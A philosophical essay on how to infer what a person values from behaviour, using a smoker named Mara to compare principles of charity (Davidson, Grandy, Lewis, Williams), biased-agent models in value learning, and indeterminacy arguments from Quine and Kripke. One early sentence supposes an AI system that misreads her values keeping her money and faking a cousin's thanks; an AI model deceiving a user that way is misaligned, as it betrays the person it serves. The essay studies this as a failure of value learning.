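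This works for every act and every piece of evidence, as long as the bubble is large enough to contain everything Mara perceives and does. If her cousin's thanks appear on her phone, the phone and the message are inside the bubble too. The interpretation therefore satisfies the principle of fit, at least if the value of an act depends on how probable each outcome is given that she performs it. Lewis preferred a decision theory based on what an act would cause. Williams found that the original argument fails under that theory, though he offers ways to generalise the argument.

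A smaller change is enough to get Mara's values wrong. Suppose we keep her beliefs, including that her cousin exists, but give each ordinary world the average value of all the worlds that are the same near her. All the expected values stay the same. This Mara cares only about her surroundings. She values sending the money and receiving thanks, but doesn't care whether her cousin eats. Offering her a way to help in secret wouldn't reveal this, because accepting the offer would also happen near her. But an AI system that acted on this interpretation could keep the money and fake the thanks.

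### Four rules

Quine used charity mainly as a check on translation. He thought that if a translation implies that a whole community denies simple logic, the translator has probably made a mistake. *Knowledge and Content* (Siantonas, 2023) traces how later philosophers turned this check into a general method for interpreting people.

Davidson wanted the interpreter to interpret a speaker as being right, in the interpreter's own view, as often as possible. He thought that we can identify a mistake only against a background of true beliefs. If someone says there is milk in the fridge when there isn't, we take her to be wrong about milk and fridges because we assume she knows roughly what they are. If she were wrong about that too, we would have little reason to think she was talking about a fridge. On these grounds, Davidson even doubted that anyone had ever really believed the earth was flat.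 He also required coherence. Lillehammer explains in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* that a person's beliefs must be largely consistent with each other, and her actions must mostly serve her desires given those beliefs.

Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that the interpretation that makes a speaker right can be the wrong one. In his example, a party guest called Paul says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. Paul can see a man drinking a martini, but that man isn't a philosopher. A philosopher is also drinking one in the garden, out of Paul's sight. Taking Paul to mean the man in the garden would make his remark true, but he obviously means the man he can see, and he is wrong about him. Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, which is to interpret others by analogy with ourselves. In Paul's position we might easily have made the same mistake, and we would have had no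 beliefs about the man in the garden.

Davidson accepted some of this. Even in 1973 he allowed for intelligible errors, and he moved from maximising agreement to optimising it. But Grandy's principle is hard to apply to Mara because of the reason he gave for it. He thought that the main purpose of translation was to predict behaviour, and that we predict best by using ourselves as a model. Siantonas illustrates this with a man who apparently wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve Leeds United's shots on goal, which would leave us with no idea what he might do next. Mara's predictor, however, already predicts what she will do next, and a perfect predictor would not need charity if prediction were the only reason for it.

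Lewis had a different reason. As Elliott explains, he thought that our ordinary understanding of people partly defines what beliefs and desires are, so an interpretation that makes no human sense is for that reason a poor candidate for the truth. He also spoke of principles of humanity, and they restrict three things:

- **Basic desires.** The craving for a saucer of mud belongs here.
- **What a person finds plausible before she has any evidence.** Someone who has only ever seen green emeralds should not expect the next one to be blue.
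- **What a belief or desire can be about.** Lewis excluded gerrymandered contents, such as wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

These are presumptions that other evidence can override. Elliott compares them to choosing the zero point and the unit of a temperature scale. Many scales represent the same relations between temperatures, and we have to fix a few points before a number means anything. But the comparison understates the stakes a little, because Mara's cousin could go hungry if we choose the wrong interpretation, while nothing depends on whether we choose Celsius or Fahrenheit.

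In *Reply to Critics* (2021), Williams replaces all this with a single standard, that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person responds best to reasons, for belief as well as action. This standard can favour attributing a false belief. The philosopher Imogen Dickie put to him the case of Sally, who sees one red ball after another turn upwards because a demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet. Sally concludes that all red balls turn upwards. Williams thinks she is wrong but justified, because this is the best explanation of what she has seen. So an interpretation that attributes the belief to her makes her more responsive to reasons, though less often right.

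All four rules exclude the bubble interpretation. It would make nearly all of Karl's beliefs about distant places false, and nobody with an ordinary education would share them. On Lewis's principles, it would mean that Karl has a very strange sense of what is plausible. On Williams's, it would mean that he is ignoring excellent evidence that the world continues past the horizon.

The Mara who cares only about her surroundings is harder to exclude, because all her beliefs can be true and well supported. To reject this interpretation, we need a rule about what people value. Grandy could say that most of us, if we sent money to a cousin, would care whether she ate. Williams could say that the cousin's hunger is the reason to send it. Lewis's principles are less decisive, since wanting thanks is much easier to understand than wanting mud. But this Mara would have to value each nearby event exactly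 as much as it would matter to someone who cared about the distant outcomes it indicates, so her values look gerrymandered.

### What each rule says to do about Mara

The four rules also exclude the mirror-image interpretation, in which Mara wants to ruin her health and almost always fails. She would be acting against her own desires all day, which would violate Davidson's coherence requirement, and a basic desire for bad lungs is about as hard to understand as a craving for mud. This is a substantial result, because no amount of behavioural evidence could exclude that interpretation. It is harder to use the rules to choose between the craving and the enjoyment.

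An interpreter who follows Davidson will look for a reading on which the sentences Mara holds true are true. She seems to hold true that quitting matters more to her than anything else. Davidson discussed a nearly identical remark in 1978, in a passage that *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* (Ludwig, 2020) quotes. He held that anyone who honestly says "It is desirable that I stop smoking" has some positive attitude towards stopping, and will stop if nothing prevents him, he knows how to, and "he has no contrary values or desires". So if Mara is honest, she wants to quit to some extent, and something is stopping her. It could be a craving she would gladly be rid of, or a pleasure she values. If she talks about quitting only to please her friends, she doesn't hold the sentence true, so charity gives the interpreter no reason to look for a reading on which it is true.

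Grandy's interpreter uses himself as the model and asks what he would want in her position. Two men can both follow this rule and interpret her differently. One who gave up smoking after years of hating every cigarette will probably think she has a craving, while one who smokes happily, and tells his family he is about to stop so that they will leave him alone, will probably think she is doing the same.

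Lewis's principles allow both readings, since cravings and pleasures are equally familiar. But he wanted interpreters to attribute attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the person's life, so Mara's biography could help them choose. If she nursed her father through lung cancer, her talk of quitting is unlikely to be only for show.

Under Williams's standard, we have to compare different failures. If Mara has a craving, her values respond well to the reasons she has, but her behaviour at the shop does not. If she simply likes smoking, her behaviour makes sense given her values, but she may be giving too little weight to her health. To decide which Mara responds better overall, we need to know how strong a reason her health is compared with her pleasure, and how bad weakness of will is compared with poor priorities. *Normative Reference Magnets* openly combines Williams's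 theory of interpretation with first-order normative assumptions, meaning direct claims about what is right or what people have reason to do. This seems more honest than hiding such claims inside a word like "intelligible", but it means we need our own views about smoking before we can find out Mara's.

### Models of biased agents

Value-learning researchers do something similar when they decide which mistakes a person could be making. Evans and colleagues described an agent by how much it values each outcome, what it believes, how randomly it acts, and how steeply it discounts the future. An algorithm then calculated which combinations best explained the agent's actions.

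They also distinguished naive agents from sophisticated ones. Suppose that a cigarette is worth 10 to Mara when she gets it and −14 one step later, and that she divides the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *d*. At the counter, buying is worth 10 − 14/2 = 3, so she buys. Three steps earlier, it is worth 10/4 − 14/5 = −0.3, so she prefers not to buy. If she is naive, she wrongly expects to resist, so she takes the shortest way home, which passes the shop. If she is sophisticated, she predicts that she would buy, so she takes a longer way home that avoids the shop.

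The longer way home would be useful evidence, because a person who simply enjoyed smoking would have no obvious reason to avoid the shop, while someone with a craving would. But she might also like long walks, or be on her way to another shop without knowing that it has closed. The algorithm also allowed for false beliefs like this. In one example, an agent walks past a closed noodle shop on the way to a vegetarian café, and the algorithm couldn't rule out that the agent had wanted noodles.

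#### The comparison with human readers

The researchers checked the algorithm against people's judgments in three experiments. The participants who blamed temptation for a trip to the doughnut shop were in the first. Another group in that experiment saw the agent take a long route to the café and gave the highest ratings to the explanation that it was avoiding temptation.

In the second experiment, people saw only one episode and weren't told whether the agent knew which places were open. Thirty-one people wrote explanations of the route that ended in doughnuts, and 40 wrote explanations of the long route to the café. The researchers sorted these explanations into categories, and the three best categories for each route were the same for people and the algorithm. But false beliefs and simple preferences now ranked above temptation for both, because temptation explains these routes only if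 the agent's values fall within a narrow range. Most people considered weakness of will only when they had some reason to.

In the third experiment, 50 people judged the same three episodes as the algorithm, and 54% concluded that the agent preferred the café to the doughnuts. The algorithm gave that conclusion a probability of 0.59. Evans and colleagues treat the two figures as agreeing, but this is weak evidence. The 54% is 27 people, and we would expect about 25 if everyone had guessed at random. The figures also measure different things, since the first is a share of people and the second is a degree of confidence. If everyone had been 59% confident that the agent preferred the café, all 50 would have chosen it.

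A more basic limitation is that the participants saw paths drawn on a grid, with no real agent whose preferences could be used to check their answers. The experiments can show that the algorithm interprets behaviour much as people do, but they can't show that either is right. The researchers assumed that people are good at working out each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations, and named finding a standard other than human judgment as a priority for future work.

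#### Learning the biases as well

This algorithm estimates from data how steeply a person discounts and whether she foresees her own lapses, but it can find only the biases its designers have listed. If Mara buys cigarettes out of habit, and habit isn't on the list, the algorithm has to attribute her purchases to temptation, preference, a false belief or random noise. Adding habit would fix this case, but a longer list also lets more accounts of her values fit what she does. If the list included every possible planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would apply, and every reward function would be compatible with her behaviour. The alternative is to learn her biases from tasks with known goals, as *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes.

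Each of these methods contains a normative assumption, which its user has to accept before looking at any behaviour:

| Method | Normative assumption |
|---|---|
| Davidson's charity | People are mostly right, as the interpreter sees it, and mostly coherent |
| Grandy's humanity | People believe and want roughly what we would in their position |
| Lewis's humanity | Some desires, hunches and contents are too strange to attribute to a human being without special evidence |
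| Williams's reason-responsiveness | Specific claims about what people have reason to believe and do |
| The biased agents of Evans and colleagues | What a person really prefers is what she would choose if delay made no difference |
| Learning biases from tasks with known goals | We are right about what people want in those tasks, and they make similar mistakes elsewhere |

The assumption that delay should not affect value is easy to miss. In the example above, a cigarette is worth 10 − 14 = −4 to Mara if we ignore delay, so the model counts her purchase as a mistake. Someone who thought her preferences at the counter were her real ones could use the same equations, make identical predictions, and treat her resolutions at breakfast as the mistake. Most of us side with her resolutions about cigarettes, but we are less likely to side with a resolution to work through her daughter's birthday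 party if she changes her mind at the last minute and goes.

### Whose charity?

The obvious objection to charity is that the interpreter ends up finding his own values in other people. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek point out that different charitable interpreters may reach different conclusions about the same person. The ex-smoker and the happy smoker are an example. Interpreters also can't appeal to a neutral standard of rationality, since the studies that Armstrong and Mindermann cite suggest that people disagree about rationality too, and that explanations of the same behaviour vary between cultures.

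The problem is worst when the interpreter and the person have little in common. Suppose an interpreter who has never heard of religious fasting watches a healthy woman refuse food all day while she is visibly hungry. If he follows Grandy, he will ask what could make him refuse food, and he may conclude that she is ill or thinks the food is poisoned. Both interpretations are charitable, but they leave out her religion, which is what she cares about most.

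Hilary Putnam's *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'* raises a related difficulty. Charity is a rule for translating what someone says into the interpreter's own language, so if the meaning of the interpreter's words is unsettled, the translation will be too. Mara's sister can decide that Mara means the same thing by "matters" as she does, but the sister may never have decided whether something can matter to a person who does nothing about it.

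#### Davidson's reply

Davidson thought that we can't understand people at all unless we share a good many values with them. He therefore rejected the objection's assumption that we first understand people and then check whether they share our values. In a passage that Ludwig quotes, Davidson says that he must match other people's values with his own, though only "in enough to give point to our differences". To really disagree about whether Mara should quit, both sides must be talking about the same thing and care about some of the same aspects of it, such as her health and her freedom to choose.

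Davidson argued that if interpretation guarantees a shared background of values, then people who knew all the facts and understood each other fully would come to agree on their basic values. Value judgments would therefore be true or false in much the same way as factual ones. Lillehammer reports that Lewis called a Davidsonian view of mind and value "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true".

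Ludwig explains why many philosophers have found the argument unconvincing. An interpreter can use the rain to work out what "Es regnet" means because beliefs are supposed to match the world. Desires are supposed to change the world, so what a person wants is usually not there to see. When Mara wishes to be free of her craving, nothing in the room corresponds to her wish. We have to work out her desires by asking which ones would make sense of her actions given her beliefs, and this doesn't require her desires to be like ours.

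Robert Myers has tried to rescue the argument by applying it to beliefs about what people have reason to do, which he thinks influence their desires. If charity requires shared beliefs in general, it might require shared beliefs about reasons too. Ludwig doubts that Davidson held this view, since Davidson treats a value judgment as the expression of a desire in his remark about stopping smoking. Ludwig accepts that somebody could still develop the argument this way.

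Lillehammer grants Davidson his theory of interpretation but argues that it guarantees agreement only on rather formal values, such as being consistent and pursuing one's aims effectively, and not on justice or on whether ice cream is better than pickled eels. Davidson had argued that two people who use the same concept must share criteria for applying it, so if they disagree, at least one of them has a fact wrong. Lillehammer replies that the criteria may themselves involve values, as when the rightness of paying someone a compliment depends on whether it will do him good. He adds that people may reasonably extend a concept to new cases in different ways, and that competent speakers argue about the criteria themselves. For example, communists, liberals and the Taliban all believe in justice, and their dispute about it doesn't seem to be about the facts alone.

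He adds that Davidson's version of charity may allow even the desire for a saucer of mud, because one bizarre desire is compatible with a mostly coherent mind that responds to the world much as ours do. Lewis's principles rule out that desire because they restrict individual desires, while Davidson's apply to a person's attitudes taken together.

Lillehammer's conclusion seems right, and it partly supports Davidson, who has a good answer to anyone who thinks Mara's values might be completely alien or the reverse of what they appear to be. But her sister and her doctor already agree that she is fairly consistent, cares about her health and likes some pleasures. They disagree about how much her health matters to her compared with those pleasures, and a shared background leaves room for that kind of disagreement.

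### Could a predictor learn charity from text?

People rarely write down the rules they use to interpret each other, but novels, advice columns and court judgments are full of claims about what somebody really wanted. A system that learned to predict such text might learn the rules as well. Elliott suggests that our everyday understanding of people is like our understanding of grammar, whose rules we follow without being able to state them. Language models learned to write grammatical English without being given a list of its rules, so they could plausibly pick up our understanding of people in the same way.

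If so, the system would learn to reject the bubble, the saucer of mud and the mirror image of Mara, since almost no human interpreter would take them seriously. This would be a real improvement over a predictor that has data only on what Mara does. It wouldn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because we would be adding the assumption that what people write about each other's values is mostly true.

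However, the system would have to learn *human* charity: it would need to know how people interpret each other and use that knowledge whether or not it shared their outlook. If it applied Grandy's rule from its own point of view, it would attribute its own attitudes, if it has any, to Mara, and they may be nothing like hers.

It would also learn more than one version. Doctors write about smokers differently from smokers' friends, and a novelist may be kinder than either. A system trained on the answers of the 50 people in Evans and colleagues' third experiment would learn that 27 of them chose the café and 23 the doughnuts. If it reported the majority view, its users would be assuming that the majority is right about what people value. They could give more weight to people who know Mara well, which seems better, though her friends may be the people she is trying to please. If her sister asks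 whether to hide the cigarettes, the system can predict what a doctor, a friend or most strangers would say, but she will still have to decide whom to trust.

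## Whether there is a fact about what a person values

Mara's doctor thinks that she has a craving to smoke and would gladly be rid of it. Her oldest friend thinks that she likes smoking and talks about quitting to keep people happy. Suppose that both readings are charitable and can account for everything she does and would do. If she turned down a painless cure that nobody else would ever hear about, for instance, the doctor could say that she was afraid it would fail. In that case, there may be no fact about which of them is right.

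As the philosopher Piers Rawling explains, Davidson thought that many interpretations, perhaps infinitely many, would fit a person's behaviour and satisfy the principle of charity.

A realist about values thinks that one of these interpretations is true and that we lack the evidence to tell which. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson took this view of Karla's beliefs and desires. Anti-realists think that an interpreter projects beliefs and desires onto a physical system, or constructs them while interpreting it.

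If Mara's behaviour doesn't settle what she values, realists have to say what does. Her brain might. But if even two physically identical Maras could want different things, the fact about what she wants would have to be non-physical. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that some philosophers trace beliefs and desires partly to what a person's experiences are like. Her experiences might settle whether Mara feels pleasure when she smokes, but it is less clear that they would settle whether the pleasure matters to her.

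### Quine's rabbit

The best-known argument that there may be no missing fact is about translation. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that it means "Rabbit". To test this, he asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether people agree. He doesn't know their words for yes and no, but he can work out which is probably yes by repeating their own remarks back to them and seeing which response he usually gets. Eventually he finds that they agree to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations where he would agree to "Rabbit?".

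As a translation of the whole remark, this is an ordinary hypothesis that is either right or wrong. The problem is what the *word* applies to. It could be rabbits, brief stages of a rabbit's life, or rabbit parts that are still attached. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of it.

He could point twice, a minute apart, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but first he has to translate "is the same as". Suppose he points to one rabbit both times and people say yes. If their phrase means "is the same as", gavagais are rabbits, because he pointed to a different rabbit stage each time. If it means "is a stage of the same animal as", gavagais are rabbit stages. He can keep either translation of "gavagai" by choosing the matching translation of the phrase. Similarly, an interpreter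 could keep a strange account of Mara's desires by changing the beliefs about the rain he attributes to her.

Quine thought translators could make such adjustments throughout a language. Two translation manuals could then fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences. He thought neither manual would be the correct one, because the choice between them is not "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

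This differs from an ordinary lack of evidence. A. W. Moore, in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, distinguishes two ways in which theories can be equivalent. They are empirically equivalent if they are compatible with the same possible evidence, and physically equivalent if they are compatible with the same arrangements of whatever physics treats as fundamental. Two theories about the shape of the universe might be empirically equivalent because, in each, objects shrink or stretch as they move in a way that compensates for the theory's geometry. But the theories describe different physical events, so at most one is true, even if nobody can find out which. Quine held that rival translation manuals are physically equivalent as well, so someone who knew the whole physical state of the world would have no more reason than the linguist to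 choose one of them.

Quine didn't think of reference as an undetected natural relation linking the word "rabbit" to rabbits or to rabbit stages. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) points out that he was prepared to say a neighbour's word "rabbit" could correctly be taken to refer to cabbages, although no relevant physical difference separated the neighbour from himself. He could hardly have said this if he had thought reference was a hidden physical link.

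Moore asks how anyone could know that the choice between two biological theories is merely underdetermined while the choice between two translation manuals is indeterminate. He thinks any answer reintroduces a distinction that Quine rejected, between sentences that are true because of the facts and sentences that are true because of their meaning alone. Moore's objection doesn't refute the argument about rabbits, but it makes it harder to be confident about whether Mara's values are indeterminate or merely underdetermined.

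Quine applied his argument to people who share a language too. He thought that, with enough ingenuity, we could attribute unimagined views to a compatriot and still fit everything she would ever say. But his example is rather harmless, because a cook asked for gavagai stew will serve the same meal whichever translation manual he uses. Different interpretations of Mara's values would lead to different actions, since her doctor would hide her cigarettes and her friend would put them back.

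### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Davidson agreed that interpretation is indeterminate but didn't think it mattered much. Pietroski (1994) sets out Davidson's reasons in *A Defense of Derangement*. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and nobody concludes that there is no fact about how cold it is. Davidson said the same about values. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much a person values three things, then −17, −2 and 13 capture it equally well, and he wrote that "indeterminacy of this kind cannot be of genuine concern."

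We get the second set of numbers from the first by multiplying by 15 and subtracting 32. The steps between the three things remain equal, so the person's choices between gambles stay the same. On the first scale, an even chance of the worst or the best thing is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the same as the middle one. On the second, it is worth (−17 + 13)/2 = −2, again the same as the middle one. The minus signs don't mean she dislikes anything, since the zero point is arbitrary.

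In general, two value functions differ only in their zero point and unit if

*U*′ = *aU* + *b*, where *a* is greater than 0.

The doctor's and the friend's readings of Mara fail this test. If leaving her cigarettes alone is worth 0 to her on both readings, and hiding them is worth 3 on the doctor's and −2 on the friend's, then *b* has to be 0 and *a* has to be −2/3, which is not greater than 0. The doctor and the friend both use "better for Mara" in the usual direction, so they disagree about what is better for her. They are not just using reversed scales, like a thermometer that gives larger numbers for colder days, which would not mislead anyone who knew about it. The mirror image of Mara might be an odd notation of that kind.

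Davidson could answer that two readings with opposite recommendations differ in a way that matters, so at least one of them must be wrong. That answer is consistent, but it means the comparison can't reassure Mara's sister. She would first have to know that the remaining readings differ only in notation, and she can't establish that from the evidence she has.

*On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) distinguishes indeterminacy about what words refer to from indeterminacy about truth, and asks whether both have an equivalent in measurement. Temperature scales seem to be a better analogy for indeterminacy of reference. "There's a rabbit" and "there's a rabbit stage" are true on the same occasions, just as "0 degrees Celsius" and "32 degrees Fahrenheit" are. If "Mara wants to quit" is true on one interpretation and false on another, the interpretations are more like two thermometers,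 one indicating that a pond has frozen and the other that it hasn't.

The comparison can fail even when two readings agree about all of Mara's preferences. Decision theory allowed two accounts of what she thinks about nicotine patches, with different values and different probabilities, on which she ranks every piece of news about them in the same order. If we use her own probabilities, trying the patches is worth exactly 0 on both accounts, the same as not bothering. Now suppose that her doctor knows from trials how often the patches work for people like her, and that an AI system combines his figures with her values:

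| What the patches do | Doctor's probability | Value to Mara, first account | Value to Mara, second account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the craving | 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Make her ill | 0.3 | −2 | −4 |
| **Expected value of trying them** | | **0.4** | **−0.53** |

The system recommends the patches on the first account and advises against them on the second. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes a recommendation like this. The numbers for Mara's values can be used only together with the numbers for her beliefs, so a system that corrects her beliefs while keeping her values needs the true account. Showing Mara the trial results and letting her choose would be safer, because both accounts predict the same choice. They give her the same preferences after any news and differ only about what she would conclude from the results.

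We also know what the two temperature scales both measure. Pietroski notes that claims about heat can in principle be reduced to claims about molecular motion. He doesn't think Davidson needs a similar reduction for meaning. But someone asking whether two accounts of Mara describe the same state will naturally want to know what that state is, and her brain seems the obvious place to look.

### Would facts inside the head decide?

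Davidson's interpreter worked from behaviour, and Lewis's from all the physical facts. Chalmers adds what he calls computational interpretation, which starts from facts about the algorithm a system is running, the states it is in, and relevant parts of its surroundings. For an artificial neural network, these facts include how its units are connected, how strong the connections are, how active each unit is, and the network's history.

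Internal evidence could matter because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Two different brains could make Mara act identically in every situation. In one, a process that compares her options at the shop scores smoking highest, and she buys a pack. In the other, the same process scores going home highest, but the sight of the packs interrupts it and triggers the purchase. We would naturally say that Mara wants to smoke in the first case and has a craving in the second, but we could not tell which case was hers even from a complete record of what she would do.

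Chalmers points out that goals are easy to confuse with beliefs if we look only at which concepts are active in a system. An AI system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened, or it may be trying to cause one. Philosophers mostly rely on two principles to determine what an internal state represents. The first is based on what information the state carries, so a unit that becomes active when cats are present may represent cats. The second is based on how the system uses the state. If making the unit more active leads the system to seek out cats, that is also evidence that the unit represents cats.

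Researchers combined these principles in an experiment that Chalmers describes. They trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. They then changed the activity that represented a black piece on one square to the activity for a white piece, and the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network represented the board. Such a representation is something like a belief, though, and a similar experiment on a goal would have to change what the network was trying to achieve.

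This would be harder to do for what matters to Mara. Chalmers says the principle about information works less well for abstract concepts like democracy, while theories based on use often leave much indeterminate. Nobody has anything close to a complete theory of which physical conditions give a system a particular belief or desire. He thinks partial theories are within reach and that work on AI systems may help develop them.

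Quine argued that facts about the brain would not settle which translation is correct. He granted that a bilingual person might have neural states that link each sentence to a translation. But another bilingual could have different links, translate differently, and still speak both languages exactly as the first does. The links would only be facts about each person's private habits.

This is a good reply about language, which people learn from each other in public. Quine said he wanted to avoid a speaker's "idiosyncratic neural routings" because he was interested in the usage that society had taught her. The reply is weaker when applied to values, because a difference between Mara's brain and someone else's that nobody around her would ever notice might be one her sister wants to know about.

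Armstrong has a different objection that applies directly to values. In the discussion of his *Learning human preferences* (2020), Byrnes asked whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a function that maps a snapshot of the brain to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

Armstrong agreed in substance in his next post. He compared knowing how a brain works to having a program's source code without helpful names. We can see that one module sends signals to another, but no module is labelled "preferences". We could give that label to the module someone else would call "beliefs", or we could say that nearly the whole program selects actions and that preferences are just a wire running into it. To rule out such labellings, we need assumptions about what a preference is, for example that preferences change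 more slowly than beliefs.

In the example of the two imagined brains, we assumed that what Mara wants comes from the process that compares options, and that the interruption is a mistake. Someone else could say that the interruption expresses what she really wants, and that the comparison only repeats what doctors have taught her to say. A scan would show both processes but wouldn't settle which interpretation is right.

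Armstrong went further in his reply to the critic who compared the problem with physics, writing that dividing a person into a planner and a reward function is a stance we take, not a natural fact about the world. One commenter thought the division might be more natural than that. When hockey teams change ends, for example, it is much easier to describe what happens next if we have separated what each team wants from how it plays. Since people find the division useful, the commenter expected that an AI system would too. Armstrong answered that people find such divisions easier because they have a theory of mind, an everyday grasp of what others think and want. He said the division need not be simple for a system without one, but he allowed that it might be and thought the question worth testing.

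How much we would have to assume depends on how brains are organised. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a system can learn the difference between preferences and biases from a few labelled examples, and can then use psychology papers and novels. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases share too many mechanisms. He thinks anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant number on what people will pay, is formally very close to a taste, and that moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. A more intelligent system would not do better in that case, because the categories are not well separated.

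Realists can accept that an interpreter needs a rule for inferring preferences from a brain, but they will say that one such rule is correct and that a finished theory of the mind would contain it. Armstrong's assumptions look more like choices we make because of what we want to do with the result. Under either view, brain data could greatly narrow down the accounts of what Mara values, but only after somebody has supplied the rule.

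### Acting when several attributions survive

An AI system that has to help Mara must act without waiting for philosophers to agree, even though what it should do depends partly on which of them is right.

If realists are right, it makes sense to keep gathering evidence. One commenter on *Learning human preferences* suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If a person's preferences are the same in both cases, any difference must come from bias. Mara approves of quitting but buys cigarettes, so a bias must be distorting either her approval or her purchases. The comparison doesn't show which, since the bias could be a wish to please her friends as easily as a craving. The commenter accepted that the method would still need some explicit information about what counts as a bias.

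A realist can also act before the evidence is complete. If the doctor's reading has a probability of 0.6 and the friend's 0.4, hiding the cigarettes has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 for Mara, which is better than leaving them. This calculation makes no sense if no fact favours either reading, because the 0.6 would not be the probability of anything.

Someone who takes Quine's view of values could instead have the system act only where the remaining attributions agree. It would do something for Mara if at least one of them counts it as better than doing nothing and none counts it as worse. Here is how that might work with the three accounts of her that seemed plausible from the start:

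| Action | She has a craving | She likes smoking | She cares about both and hasn't decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a lung check | Better | Better | Better |
| Mention once that patches are free | Better | No worse | Better |
| Hide her cigarettes | Better | Worse | Unclear |
| Buy her a carton | Worse | Better | Unclear |

The system can book the check and mention the patches. So indeterminacy about the craving doesn't make every account of what Mara values acceptable. Moore makes a related point about Quine. On Moore's reading, Quine holds that no fact settles the choice between one account of what words refer to and an equivalent rival, which is weaker than denying that there are any facts about reference, as he is sometimes said to do. In the same way, there may be no fact that favours the doctor's account over the friend's, but many facts count against the claim that Mara is indifferent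 to her health or wants nothing at all.

The rule doesn't settle whether to hide the cigarettes or leave them, and a system that does nothing in such cases has in practice sided with the friend. The rule also depends on how many attributions we allow. If we allowed the mirror image of Mara again, the lung check would count as worse on one account, and the system could no longer book it. Acting on what the attributions share therefore requires charity, or some other normative assumption, to limit the number of attributions.

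On Davidson's view, the system could use any of the correct schemes as long as it didn't mix them. Someone who reads 30 degrees on a Fahrenheit thermometer and dresses for 30 degrees Celsius will be cold. The system that combined Mara's values with her doctor's probabilities ran a similar risk. When the schemes lead to opposite actions, Davidson's comparison with temperature scales doesn't help the system choose between them.

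The system could also ask Mara to settle the matter. If there is already a fact about what she values, her answer is more evidence about it, and she may be wrong. But if she has never resolved the conflict, she might make it true that quitting matters most to her by deciding that it comes first and arranging her life around it.

A perfect predictor could forecast what she would decide, but if the system acted on the forecast, she would no longer be making the decision. Somebody would also still have to choose when to ask, because she might tell the system to hide the cigarettes at breakfast and to give them back at seven in the evening.

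## When people's judgments are not a guide to their values

Mara's judgments can be mistaken at breakfast as well as at seven in the evening. Suppose she switches to cigarettes sold as "light" and tells her sister that this is a good compromise because they will harm her lungs less. But smokers tend to draw harder on light cigarettes and take in about as much tar as before. The predictor also forecast this remark, and nothing in its output shows that the remark is mistaken.

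### Forgetting to carry

The philosopher Saul Kripke found a similar problem in arithmetic, which he presented in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his argument. Suppose you have never dealt with numbers as large as 57, and you now add 68 and 57 and get 125. A sceptic suggests that you have always used "plus" to mean a different function, "quaddition", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, you should have answered 5. Kripke agreed that the suggestion is crazy, but every sum you had done before fits it, and he asked what fact about you makes it false.

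Kripke denies that you meant addition simply because you were disposed to give the sum, even for numbers nobody had asked you about. One of his objections is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so she says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function like addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. Even a list of her answers to every possible sum would fit both accounts, much as Mara's behaviour fits both a person who gets what she wants and one who always fails to.

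We could watch how Smith reacts to correction. If she counts out 19 pebbles and then 19 more, she will probably find 38 and take back her answer. This is good evidence that she means addition, but taking back an answer is just another of her dispositions, and we still have to decide that her second answer shows what she meant rather than her first. That seems obvious with pebbles, but less so when a confident colleague talks someone out of a correct answer.

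The philosopher Jared Warren proposes counting only the answers people give in normal situations, when they are not drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired. On his view, Jones means addition if she is almost certain to give the sum in such situations. But according to the encyclopedia, she could also mean some other function and be getting it wrong every time. To rule this out, Warren would apparently have to include in his description of a normal situation that Jones means addition, which is what he wanted to explain.

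Lewis thought that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, because someone who quadds has to start doing something different at 57. This is a good reply to the sceptic, but it may not settle what Smith means, since adding without carrying is also a regular procedure.

The solution Kripke offered on Wittgenstein's behalf relies on other people. We say that someone means addition when her answers agree with ours often enough, especially on simple sums. This works well for arithmetic, where nearly everyone agrees. But Mara's doctor and her oldest friend disagree about smoking, so her sister has no agreed answers to check Mara's against.

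Kripke also objected that dispositions are the wrong kind of fact, because they determine what Smith *will* answer, whereas what she means by "plus" determines what she *should* answer. Philosophers still argue about whether meanings create obligations of this sort. But the distinction is hard to avoid in Mara's case, because her sister already knows that Mara will call light cigarettes a good compromise and wants to know whether Mara is right by Mara's own standards.

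### A judgment that rests on a false belief

Mara's remark about light cigarettes is an easier case than Smith's sums. She wants to protect her lungs, and light cigarettes won't do that. Anyone who knows both facts can see her mistake without having a view about how much her health ought to matter to her.

But an observer has to know that Mara's judgment depends on the false belief. She may prefer the taste of light cigarettes and mention her lungs because it sounds better. The natural test is to tell her about the tar. If she stops calling the switch a good compromise, her judgment probably depended on the belief. If she still calls it one, taste may have been her reason all along, or she may not believe the research, or she may be making excuses.

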